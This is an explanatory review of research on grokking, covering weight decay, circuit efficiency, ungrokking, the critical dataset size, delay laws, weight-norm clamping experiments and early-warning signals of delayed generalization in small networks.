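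A lazy network groks only if its starting features suit the task poorly and the amount of data falls in a certain range. To learn a quadratic function of $D$ inputs, a model with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a network that learns features can learn it from on the order of $D$. Between those amounts, the network generalizes only after it learns features. In the team's experiments on such a function, a network trained on 50 examples never generalized, one trained on 120 grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

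In this account, weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. A network stays lazy only if its weights change in a coordinated way that preserves its features, but weight decay shrinks all the weights regardless of the effect on those features. Kumar and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but they tested a consequence of it. Increasing the transformer's weight decay fivefold removed the delay, and making the network lazier brought it back.

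However, the same transformer stopped behaving like a fixed-feature model soon after training began, well before it generalized. The team concluded that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking without weight decay. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss, and its weight norm rose during training. The same happened with the quadratic function. They present both results as counterexamples to theories that attribute generalization to a falling weight norm, including the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues.

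These results appear to conflict with a statement by Boursier and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Whether they do depends largely on what counts as fitting the data. With squared error and no weight decay, a network that reaches exactly zero loss has zero gradient, so it stops changing and cannot improve later. But a network can have a low training loss, or even perfect training accuracy, while small errors remain, and the gradients from those errors can keep changing its features. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit in their experiments as imperfect.

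*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model in which this happens. Each input contains one weak but reliable feature, a number of size $\varepsilon$ whose sign always gives the label, and $d$ random numbers unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the reliable feature by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each random number by its own single weight.

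Because the random numbers are much larger than the reliable feature, the model quickly finds chance patterns in them that account for most of the training labels. If there are fewer random numbers than training examples, the patterns can't account for the labels exactly. The remaining error slowly strengthens the reliable feature. Its contribution to the output, $c = \varepsilon uv$, approximately follows

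$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)c\,(1-c)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. With 400 examples, 360 random numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the natural unit of time for this growth is 500, while the chance patterns settle much sooner. A contribution that starts very small needs several such units. If there are more random numbers than examples, the chance patterns fit the labels completely, no error remains to strengthen the reliable feature, and test accuracy stays near chance.

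Weight decay lengthens the delay in this model because it shrinks the weak feature's two weights while they are still growing. At a strength of 0.001 in the example above, it drives $c$ to zero and the model never generalizes. However, the model is given its useful feature from the start, so it can't show how weight decay affects a network that has to discover one.

Even without weight decay, training a classifier can continue indefinitely, because cross-entropy never reaches zero. As the weights grow, their direction slowly turns toward the solution with the widest margin. Lyu and colleagues confirmed that their modular-addition network eventually generalizes in this way, but its test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100 percent only between times of $10^{100}$ and $10^{10000}$. They could simulate such long times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. With weight decay, test accuracy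 in the same kind of network jumped at around ten million steps.

A network without weight decay may not grok in any realistic amount of training. This could explain why, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a one-layer transformer learned modular addition with weight decay but did not grok without it.

Weight decay may also help by limiting rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) points out that a classifier can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its outputs without changing any of its answers. The outputs eventually become so extreme that rounding errors stop the network from learning. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by keeping the numbers within a workable range.

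Forces other than weight decay, such as noise, can also move a network along the zero-loss set. If the experimenter adds a small random error to the label at every step, the network keeps moving after it has fitted the data and drifts, on average, toward regions where the loss is flatter. Lyu and colleagues describe a simple network that provably groks this way, although the transition is less sharp than with weight decay.

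*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favors solutions with many weights at zero. The network still grokked modular addition, and a weaker penalty again meant a longer delay. However, the Euclidean norm of its weights rose as it generalized, whereas that norm falls during grokking under weight decay. Lyle and colleagues say the correlation between weight norm and grokking is widely observed but the norm's causal role is unclear.

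## Why training replaces a memorizing solution with a generalizing one

Weight decay keeps shrinking a network's weights after it has fitted its training data, but this improves test performance only if solutions with smaller weights generalize better. Varma and colleagues explain that such solutions often do, because a memorizing solution needs extra weight for every example it stores, while a generalizing solution applies one rule to all of them. With enough examples, the rule can give the same answers with smaller weights, so training gradually replaces the memorizing solution with the generalizing one.

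### Logits, circuits and efficiency

A classifier gives every possible label a score, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. With 113 labels, a logit of 5 for the correct label and 0 for the rest gives the correct label a probability of 0.57. Doubling the logits raises that to 0.995. The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of this probability, falls from 0.56 to 0.005, although the network still predicts the same label.

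Larger weights usually produce larger logits and so a lower loss, but weight decay penalizes large weights. The weights settle where further growth would add as much to the penalty as it takes off the loss.

Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. When two circuits both give the right answers on the training data, their logits add up, and the training loss depends only on the sum. Training can therefore strengthen one circuit and weaken the other without raising the training loss, and the penalty on weight norm falls if the more efficient circuit grows. The two circuits produce different outputs on unseen inputs, so this shift changes the test accuracy.

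### Three conditions, and a simulation that removes two of them

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs if a task allows both a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly. The memorizing circuit then fits the data first, and the generalizing circuit replaces it later.

They checked this by simulating their lookup-table model. Training adjusts only the strengths of the model's two circuits, $w_G$ for the generalizing circuit and $w_M$ for the memorizing one. On a training input, the correct label's logit is $w_G + w_M$. On a test input, the correct label gets $w_G$ and a wrong label gets $w_M$, so the model answers correctly only if $w_G > w_M$.

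Each strength is the product of two trainable numbers, like the product $ab$ in the toy network, so the starting values control the learning speed. One of the two numbers always starts at 0. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit, which has a norm of 2 at a strength of 1. The team varied the generalizing circuit:

| Generalizing circuit | Norm at strength 1 | Second number starts at | Test loss |
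|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, slow | 1 | 0.005 | High, then falls late |
| Inefficient, slow | 4 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Efficient, fast | 1 | 1 | Falls along with training loss |

Only the first version grokked. Its generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one, while the total norm fell.

How far one circuit displaces the other depends on how quickly norm grows with strength. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no bias terms by $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^\kappa$. The simulation accordingly gives a circuit of strength $w$ the norm $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is its norm at strength 1. For $\kappa$ below 2, the penalty for a given total strength is smallest when

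$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent 3, so a circuit with half the norm of the other ends up eight times as strong. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely.

The team put all three conditions into the simulation by hand, so it shows that they suffice but not that real networks meet them.

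### The critical dataset size

Suppose a network has fitted its training set and we add one more example. If the network predicts that example incorrectly, it needs a larger weight norm to fit it while keeping its other logits as large as before. A memorizing circuit gets almost every new example wrong, so its norm has to grow with the dataset, while a generalizing circuit can keep the same norm because it already gets new examples right.

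To illustrate with invented numbers, if each memorized example adds 1 to the sum of the squared weights, storing $D$ examples takes a weight norm of $\sqrt{D}$. The rule takes a norm of 30 regardless of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Norm to memorize (invented) | Norm for the rule (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 30 |
| 900 | 30 | 30 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 30 |

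The two solutions are equally efficient at 900 examples. Varma and colleagues call this number the critical dataset size. They expect a network trained on many more examples to grok and one trained on far fewer to go on memorizing.

The strength of weight decay should not move the crossing point. With 2,500 examples, the penalty $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is $1{,}250\alpha$ for the memorizing solution and $450\alpha$ for the rule, so the rule has the smaller penalty for any positive $\alpha$. Stronger weight decay should only make the network switch to the rule sooner.

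### Measuring the norm each solution needs

Varma and colleagues tested the theory by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, a table of 12,769 sums. To compare the two solutions, they needed networks that each used only one. They produced memorizing networks by training on random labels, which follow no rule, and generalizing networks by training on large parts of the true table. They checked that a known rule accounted for more than 95 percent of the size of the generalizing networks' logits.

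That rule treats numbers as angles. For the sum $a+b$, it gives the label $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over a few whole numbers. For $60+70$ the correct label is 17, and every cosine equals 1. For the neighboring label 18, the cosine with $k=1$ is 0.998, which hardly separates the two labels, but with $k=50$ it is −0.94. The same few cosines work for every sum in the table, so a larger training set requires no more of them.

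Researchers trained many networks with different dataset sizes, weight decay strengths and random seeds, then compared the parameter norms of networks with similar logits. The memorizing networks needed larger norms as they stored more examples, while the generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size.

Both results match the theory, but they varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. The team suspects that many circuits implement the same algorithm with different efficiency, for example by using different values of $k$, and that the random starting weights determine which one a network learns.

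A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also gives a reason to expect the rule to be efficient. It applies to two-layer networks that square the inputs to their hidden units. If such a network is wide enough and separates the correct labels from the incorrect ones on the complete addition table by the widest margin possible for the size of its weights, every hidden unit must follow a cosine pattern. Because the theorem concerns the complete table, it doesn't show how many examples a network needs before the rule beats memorizing.

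The team also estimated the strength of both circuits during an ordinary grokking run picked at random. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its peak. By step 1,500 the generalizing circuit was producing larger logits than the memorizing circuit, but test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. These estimates are rough because the method counts some of the memorizing circuit's output as the generalizing circuit's.

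### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines which solution a network ends up with, removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small part of it with the labels unchanged. Training accuracy stayed at 100 percent, but when the remaining part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking.

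Final test accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This overlap is the team's most informative result, because stronger weight decay should have done more damage if it were simply gradually removing whatever the smaller dataset no longer supported. Ungrokking also appeared on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the algebra of permutations. In most of them, the threshold dataset size again did not depend on weight decay.

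Ungrokking is a kind of forgetting in which nothing new overwrites the old knowledge. Suppose someone copies a network that has grokked, then continues training one copy on the full table and the other on only a few hundred of its sums. Both copies start with the same parameters and answer every sum correctly, but the first keeps the rule and the second loses it. Their starting parameters alone can't predict this difference, so predicting how a network will change also requires knowing what data it will train on.

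Shrinking the dataset can undo generalization, but generalization can also collapse when the training data stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports large drops in test accuracy on unchanged training data, long after grokking, in two kinds of network. Weight decay made the drop smaller in one of them. The efficiency account does not explain these drops.

### Semi-grokking

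Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory then predicts either that one circuit takes over or that training ends with a mixture of the two, depending on how norm grows with strength. A mixture should produce a late rise to a middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking was hard to produce because grokking takes extremely long on small datasets, the critical dataset size varies with the seed, and test accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. The experiment used ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking.

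Many other runs semi-grokked for a while. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent test accuracy after 8 million passes through the data and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly, and its test accuracy rose to 100 percent. The team speculates that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalized fully with more time.

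Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because failing to observe it would not have refuted the theory. It does show that a network can develop further after a long plateau in test accuracy, even one lasting millions of passes.

### Where training starts

The critical size also depended on the network's history. Starting from random weights, one run reached a test accuracy of about 70 percent with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the whole table kept about the same accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000. They also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained on the same small datasets from random weights, so the random starts had not reached the lowest loss available. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

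*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) later found, on a different task, that earlier learning can also substitute for training data. The study trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number $n$ into $3n+1$. With numbers written in base 8, the transformers generalized after a long delay only when the number of training integers was below a threshold, which lay between 4,000 and 8,000. In base 6 the threshold was about 500. The rule is simpler in base 6, because the carry from each digit to the next depends only on that digit.

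Gomezjurado Gonzalez then took the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input, from a base-8 model that had trained for a long time on a small dataset, and froze it. A new output half trained on this encoder with 1,000 integers reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 27 percent on a frozen random encoder. The features that formed during the delay made up for most of the missing data.

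The thresholds fit the idea of a critical size, but they are based on which runs reached 90 percent accuracy within 30,000 steps. A run that fell short might have generalized with more training, so the thresholds may reflect learning speed as much as efficiency.

A similar problem affects *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), which reports grokking below the critical size. Singh and colleagues trained one network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on arithmetic modulo 107, a technique called distillation. With 20 percent of the table, ordinary training failed to generalize in 30,000 passes, but distillation succeeded quickly. The paper puts the critical threshold at about 25 percent of the table. However, Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 examples, only 12 percent of its table,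 and it generalized after about 18 million passes, so 20 percent may not be below the threshold. Distillation makes generalization much faster, but it may not change which solution is more efficient.

Close to a threshold, chance can decide whether a network generalizes. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters to compute $ab+cd$ modulo 10 from four digits. With 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs as training data, four of ten seeds generalized, and with 3,000 all ten did. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding, changed whether the network generalized in 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same seed, though the overall success rate barely changed. For a network this close to the threshold, even knowing all its parameters and data may not be enough to predict reliably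 whether it will generalize.

Ootani also found that as weight decay grew stronger, the success rate rose from 20 to 90 percent and then fell to zero. This is compatible with the independence from weight decay that Varma and colleagues observed, because weight decay affects how quickly networks generalize and Ootani stopped training after at most 1,500 passes.

### Why the rule arrives late

Varma and colleagues do not explain why generalizing circuits develop more slowly. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speed of memorization and generalization in small transformers of many sizes, trained on division modulo ten different primes. They measured memorization speed by counting the passes through the data a network needed to fit random labels containing as much information as the real training set. They measured generalization speed by counting the passes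 it needed to reach 99 percent test accuracy on the real task.

Small networks generalized faster than they memorized and showed no delay in generalizing, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. Larger networks did both faster, but memorization sped up more than generalization. A consistent delay appeared near the size at which memorizing and generalizing took the same time. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes for the start of grokking had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than predicted.

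This agrees with the simulation, in which grokking disappeared once the memorizing circuit lost its head start. By extrapolating the measurements, Song and Ye also estimated that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found a few exceptions up to 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199. The generalization time is an imperfect measure of how long the rule takes to develop, because a network may also memorize while it is learning to generalize.

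### Does generalizing always take less norm?

Varma and colleagues see their theory's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, since networks can grok without it. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent has other tendencies that favor the generalizing circuit and add to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but does not always disappear.

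With weight decay, the norm usually behaves as the theory predicts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers 384 training configurations for modular addition and division. In the runs whose norm it tracks, the median norm at generalization was 42 percent of the norm at memorization. In its fitted formula, doubling the share of the table used for training cuts the time to generalization to about a quarter, as expected if more data widens the gap in efficiency. But *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) describes a structured task in which adding data beyond a certain point slows generalization.

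*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked. None of its runs on sparse parity did. In that task, the label depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an even number of ones. The final norm in the sparse parity runs was larger than the norm at memorization.

Other experiments have found grokking while the weight norm rises. Singh and colleagues found that distilled networks generalized without weight decay while their norm grew, and concluded that a falling norm cannot be the main explanation for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reviews similar findings and reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that theories based on weight size ignore the structure of what a network has learned.

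A rising norm can be consistent with the efficiency account, because efficiency compares norms at equal logits. Without weight decay, a classifier's logits can keep growing, and its norm can grow with them even while the network shifts to a more efficient circuit. This explanation is weaker for the counterexample by Kumar and colleagues, whose network learned modular addition with a squared-error loss. That loss trains the outputs toward fixed targets, so a rising norm is hard to attribute to growing outputs.

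The account may also be right that training favors efficient solutions but too narrow in measuring efficiency by the ordinary norm. The formula for the final balance between circuits has a version for other measures of weight size, such as the sum of absolute values. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* proves that a broad class of penalties produces the same kind of slow late phase as weight decay. This phase ends in generalization if generalizing solutions have the property that the penalty favors. Under a penalty on absolute values, the most efficient solution has the smallest sum of absolute values, which could explain why the ordinary norm rose in that paper's experiments.

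Researchers also disagree about the order of events. Lyle and colleagues describe one theory in which the weight norm must fall into a suitable range before a network can generalize. Varma and colleagues argue that the network finds an efficient circuit first, and only then can weight decay shrink the weights without harming accuracy. Lyle and colleagues find some truth in both views.

### Tasks without two clean solutions

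The theory assumes that circuits fall into two separate families, memorizing and generalizing, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect this assumption to fail in realistic settings. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no sharp switch from memorizing to generalizing. The theory also treats weight norm as the only limited resource, although circuits in a large network may interfere with one another or share limited space in its activations.

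A network may show a grokking-like delay without a memorizing solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes linear networks that are too simple to memorize their noisy training data. They first learn one of two patterns in the data and then stall, with a higher error on the test data than on the training data. Much later they learn the second pattern, and both errors drop abruptly. This is consistent with Varma and colleagues, who argue only that their three conditions are sufficient for grokking.

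Dataset size may also matter outside arithmetic and for properties other than weight norm. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared solutions by volume, meaning how much of the surrounding weight space fits the training data almost as well. The researchers trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes and measured the volume of each solution using only a small dataset. The solutions from larger datasets also fitted the small one and generalized far better, but had much smaller volumes. Training on the small dataset alone never found these solutions. Adding data shrank all the volumes, but those of the poorly generalizing solutions shrank fastest, which made the better solutions easier to find. Modular arithmetic was a partial exception, since training on less data sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than those from larger datasets.

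## Predicting when a memorizing network will generalize

Training can take anywhere from hundreds to millions of steps to reach the generalizing solution, even when that solution needs less weight norm than the memorizing one. Researchers can't predict the delay from training accuracy, because it is already perfect. They have instead tried calculating the delay from the weight norm and looking for internal changes that come before test accuracy rises.

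### The delay law

With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, AdamW multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If nothing else moved the weights, their squared norm $V$ would fall by a factor of about $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$ in $t$ steps. Suppose a network memorizes its data at a squared norm of $V_{\text{mem}}$ and generalizes when this has fallen to $V_{\text{post}}$. The delay is then

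$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives a law of this form, up to a constant factor, for an idealized training process. Halving the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay, but doubling the norm ratio adds only a fixed number of steps.

The paper's main experiments trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97. In one set of seven runs with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307 on average. The ratio is 14 and its logarithm is 2.64, so the formula predicts a delay of about 1,320 steps, compared with a measured average of 950.

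A sweep over weight decay, with ten runs at each strength, gave these results:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
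| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

The law holds fairly well for weight decays between 0.1 and 1.0. The delay multiplied by the weight decay should be constant after adjusting for the different norm ratios, and it varies by a factor of only 1.4. At a weight decay of 5.0, the weights shrink so fast that the network never memorizes.

A simpler explanation for the failure at a weight decay of 0.01 is that the runs were too short. In 15,000 steps, weight decay that weak can reduce the squared norm by only about a quarter. If the norm had to fall as far as it did at 0.1, then by the formula, grokking would take roughly 100,000 steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether these networks would have generalized later.

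Other results fit less well. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should make grokking take ten times as long, but the average time increased 57-fold, from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. The law also underestimates the difference between tasks. For multiplication modulo 97, the norm ratio implies a delay about 20 percent longer than for addition, but the measured delay was 3.5 times as long. However, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91 across seven versions of the addition task.

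### Whether the forecast works in advance

$V_{\text{post}}$ is the norm after generalization, so it can't be measured while the network is still memorizing. The paper proposes estimating it by recording the norm for up to 100 steps after training accuracy reaches 99 percent, fitting a curve that decays toward a constant, and using that constant as $V_{\text{post}}$. The paper reports a mean error of 34.6 percent over 60 runs, with the forecast too long in 57 of them.

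In these runs, the squared norm takes about 700 steps to cover most of the distance to its final level, so the first 100 steps give the fit little information about that level.

The reported accuracy also appears to come from norms measured after generalization. For the first ten runs, the paper lists predictions calculated from the final norm, and their errors average 31 percent. The paper's interval for its forecast error on those runs, 17.6 to 44.5 percent, is centered on the same value. Such a close match would be surprising if the forecast had used estimated norms.

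Even with the final norm, the formula does worse than a constant guess. The delays in the ten runs ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps, and a constant guess of 1,000 would have been off by 12 percent on average. All 60 test runs used the same settings and grokked, so the test can't show whether the formula works with other settings or can be used to identify a network that will never generalize.

### Holding the norm in place

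A correlation between norm and delay does not show that the norm controls the delay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by fixing the norm. They trained small two-layer networks on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 59. When the team did not fix the norm, the networks grokked once it had fallen to about 54.6. This value changed by only 1 to 2 percent when the team varied the amount of training data.

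The team then repeated the runs with the same starting weights, the same data and the same early training. From a fixed point after memorization, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step, which held the total norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They ran 16 seeds for each combination of norm and learning rate:

| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Median step of grokking, learning rate 0.001 | Median step of grokking, learning rate 0.008 |
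|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at every norm tested, so 54.6 is not a threshold they have to reach. It is the norm they happen to have when they grok under ordinary weight decay. The held norm made a large difference to the timing, however. If $\rho$ is the held norm relative to the usual value, then up to about $\rho = 1.25$ the time to grokking follows

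$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Raising the held norm by a tenth of its usual value therefore roughly doubles the wait. Nearly the same exponent fitted four sizes of addition table. At 1.30 the wait grows more slowly than the formula predicts, though the figure of 27,925 is slightly too low because a few runs had not grokked when the experiment stopped at 30,000 steps. At the lower learning rate, none of the networks held at 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, so if the experiment had stopped there, a high norm would have seemed to prevent generalization altogether.

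Holding the norm below its usual value sped up grokking about as much as stronger weight decay does, so that part of the result may not be new. Holding it above its usual value delayed grokking, which is more informative because none of the weight decay strengths the team tried produced such slow grokking at such high norms.

When the team rescaled the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its usual value, and then trained normally, the median time to grokking varied by a factor of only 1.2. The norm drifted back toward its usual path. Two checkpoints whose norms differ by 30 percent may therefore generalize at about the same time, so the norm at a single checkpoint predicts the delay only weakly. Forecasting the delay requires knowing the norm's future path, which also depends on the learning rate and weight decay.

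The clamp rescales the weights thousands of times, which could itself slow learning. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tested this by continuing training from several copies of one saved state. The clamp held the norm at its saved value in one copy and 15 percent higher in another. Both went through the same repeated rescaling, but the copy with the higher norm took 3.36 times as long to grok modulo 59 and 3.27 times as long modulo 97. A copy without a clamp grokked faster than either because its norm kept falling. The paper attributes the effect to the size of the logits, which grow with the weights.

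The delay law and the original clamp experiment come from the same group, and neither paper used a transformer with more than one layer. Gunner Levi Howe, who is outside that group, found a similar effect in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026). Clamping the norm at a low value made every seed grok, at a median of 8.6 times the usual speed, and lower norms gave larger speedups. Howe's later paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), found that the exponent changes when training also pushes the network toward useful representations, so it is not always 7.5.

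### What LayerNorm changes

Many networks include layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which adjusts the activations at some point in the network to a standard average and spread. If all the weights feeding into a LayerNorm double, the activations double too, but the LayerNorm scales them back down, so the overall size of those weights has no direct effect on the network's behavior.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm and found that its total norm at grokking was no longer nearly constant, varying by 15 to 17 percent with the amount of training data. The norm of the unembedding, the matrix that turns activations into logits, varied by only 3 to 5 percent. This matrix comes after the final LayerNorm, so its size still affects the output. But holding the norm of any one group of weights, including the unembedding, above its usual value delayed grokking by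 at most a factor of about two.

Without LayerNorm, the same kind of model was even more sensitive to its total norm than the two-layer networks were. Its median time to grok was 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times the usual norm.

The position of the normalization layers also affects whether total weight norm is a useful predictor. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, adding LayerNorm cut the usual delay before generalization from about 20,000 steps to 6,250, but clamping the total weight norm still made grokking faster. That network had no LayerNorm just before its output, so larger weights could still produce larger logits. Large language models usually have a normalization layer there, so it is doubtful that their total weight norm predicts how they will develop.

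### Is the norm a cause?

Several studies conclude that the weight norm is a by-product of grokking or at most one of several influences. Golechha (2024), in *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks*, found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at norms outside the expected range, even without weight decay and while the norm was rising. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Grokking Tickets*, extracted sparse subnetworks from networks that had generalized. When trained again, these subnetworks generalized faster than dense networks with the same norm, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their size. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties and also found that extra depth can produce grokking with no explicit penalty. Lyle and colleagues instead emphasize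 the effective learning rate.

These findings show that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm and that the norm alone doesn't determine when grokking happens. They are consistent with the clamp experiments, which show that changing the norm changes the timing in some networks. Truong and colleagues limit their claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the outputs.

Their results on sparse parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones is even or odd, suggest a further limit. Unlike the networks in the delay-law paper, these did grok, but their usual norm at grokking changed with the amount of training data. Clamping the norm at a high value had no more effect than weakening the weight decay. The team suggests that sparse parity has generalizing solutions at many norms while modular addition has essentially one, but did not test this.

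Three members of the same group have also argued that the norm is not the main driver. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a network's activations concentrate in a few directions. At each training step, before computing the loss, they mixed 10 percent of another example's activations into each example's, which kept the activations spread out. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of an ordinary run, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 2 of 30 runs did not grok within 50,000 steps.

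The norm can't explain that delay, since it matched that of the ordinary runs. But mixing examples also makes the training task harder, so the experiment doesn't establish that the spread of the activations caused the delay. It also doesn't show that the norm is unimportant, because a delay can have more than one cause.

### Progress while accuracy is flat

If the useful features form gradually during the plateau, measuring them directly might forecast generalization better than the norm does. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues (2023), showed that they do form gradually. They found that a small transformer adds modulo 113 using the cosine rule described above, with a few whole numbers $k$ that differ from run to run. Knowing this let them measure the rule separately from the memorized answers.

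One of their measures, the restricted loss, uses only the part of the logits that follows the cosine patterns for those values of $k$. It falls as the rule improves, even if memorized answers still distort the full output. Another, the excluded loss, removes those patterns from the logits and computes the loss on the training data. It rises as the network comes to rely on the rule for examples it had memorized. Both measures changed while test accuracy was still flat. The sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual process in which the network built the rule and then removed the memorized answers.

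These measures are more useful for explaining a completed run than for predicting a new one. Nanda and colleagues had to know the algorithm, and they identified the relevant values of $k$ from the trained network. For most tasks, nobody knows the algorithm in advance.

### Signals that don't require the algorithm

Several studies from 2026 look for more general signs of the same reorganization. The commutator defect measures whether the order of training examples matters. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one small step on a batch $A$ and then one on a batch $B$, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two end points, the defect is

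$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches. For example, take a single weight at 2, a loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ on $A$ and $\tfrac32w^2$ on $B$, and a learning rate of 0.1. Stepping on $A$ first leads to 1.33, and stepping on $B$ first leads to 1.36. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by the product of the first step sizes, 0.1 and 0.6, gives a defect of 0.5. If the slopes were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero, so a large defect is a sign of curvature.

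Spectral entropy, the measure that Truong, Truong and colleagues use, describes how evenly the activations in the last hidden layer spread over the available directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along direction $k$ and there are $d$ directions, it is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \ln p_k$$

This equals 1 when the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 when they vary in only one. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses a third signal, class separation, which is the average squared distance between the centers of different classes divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class center. It is computed from activations on unseen examples, so memorizing the training data can't raise it.

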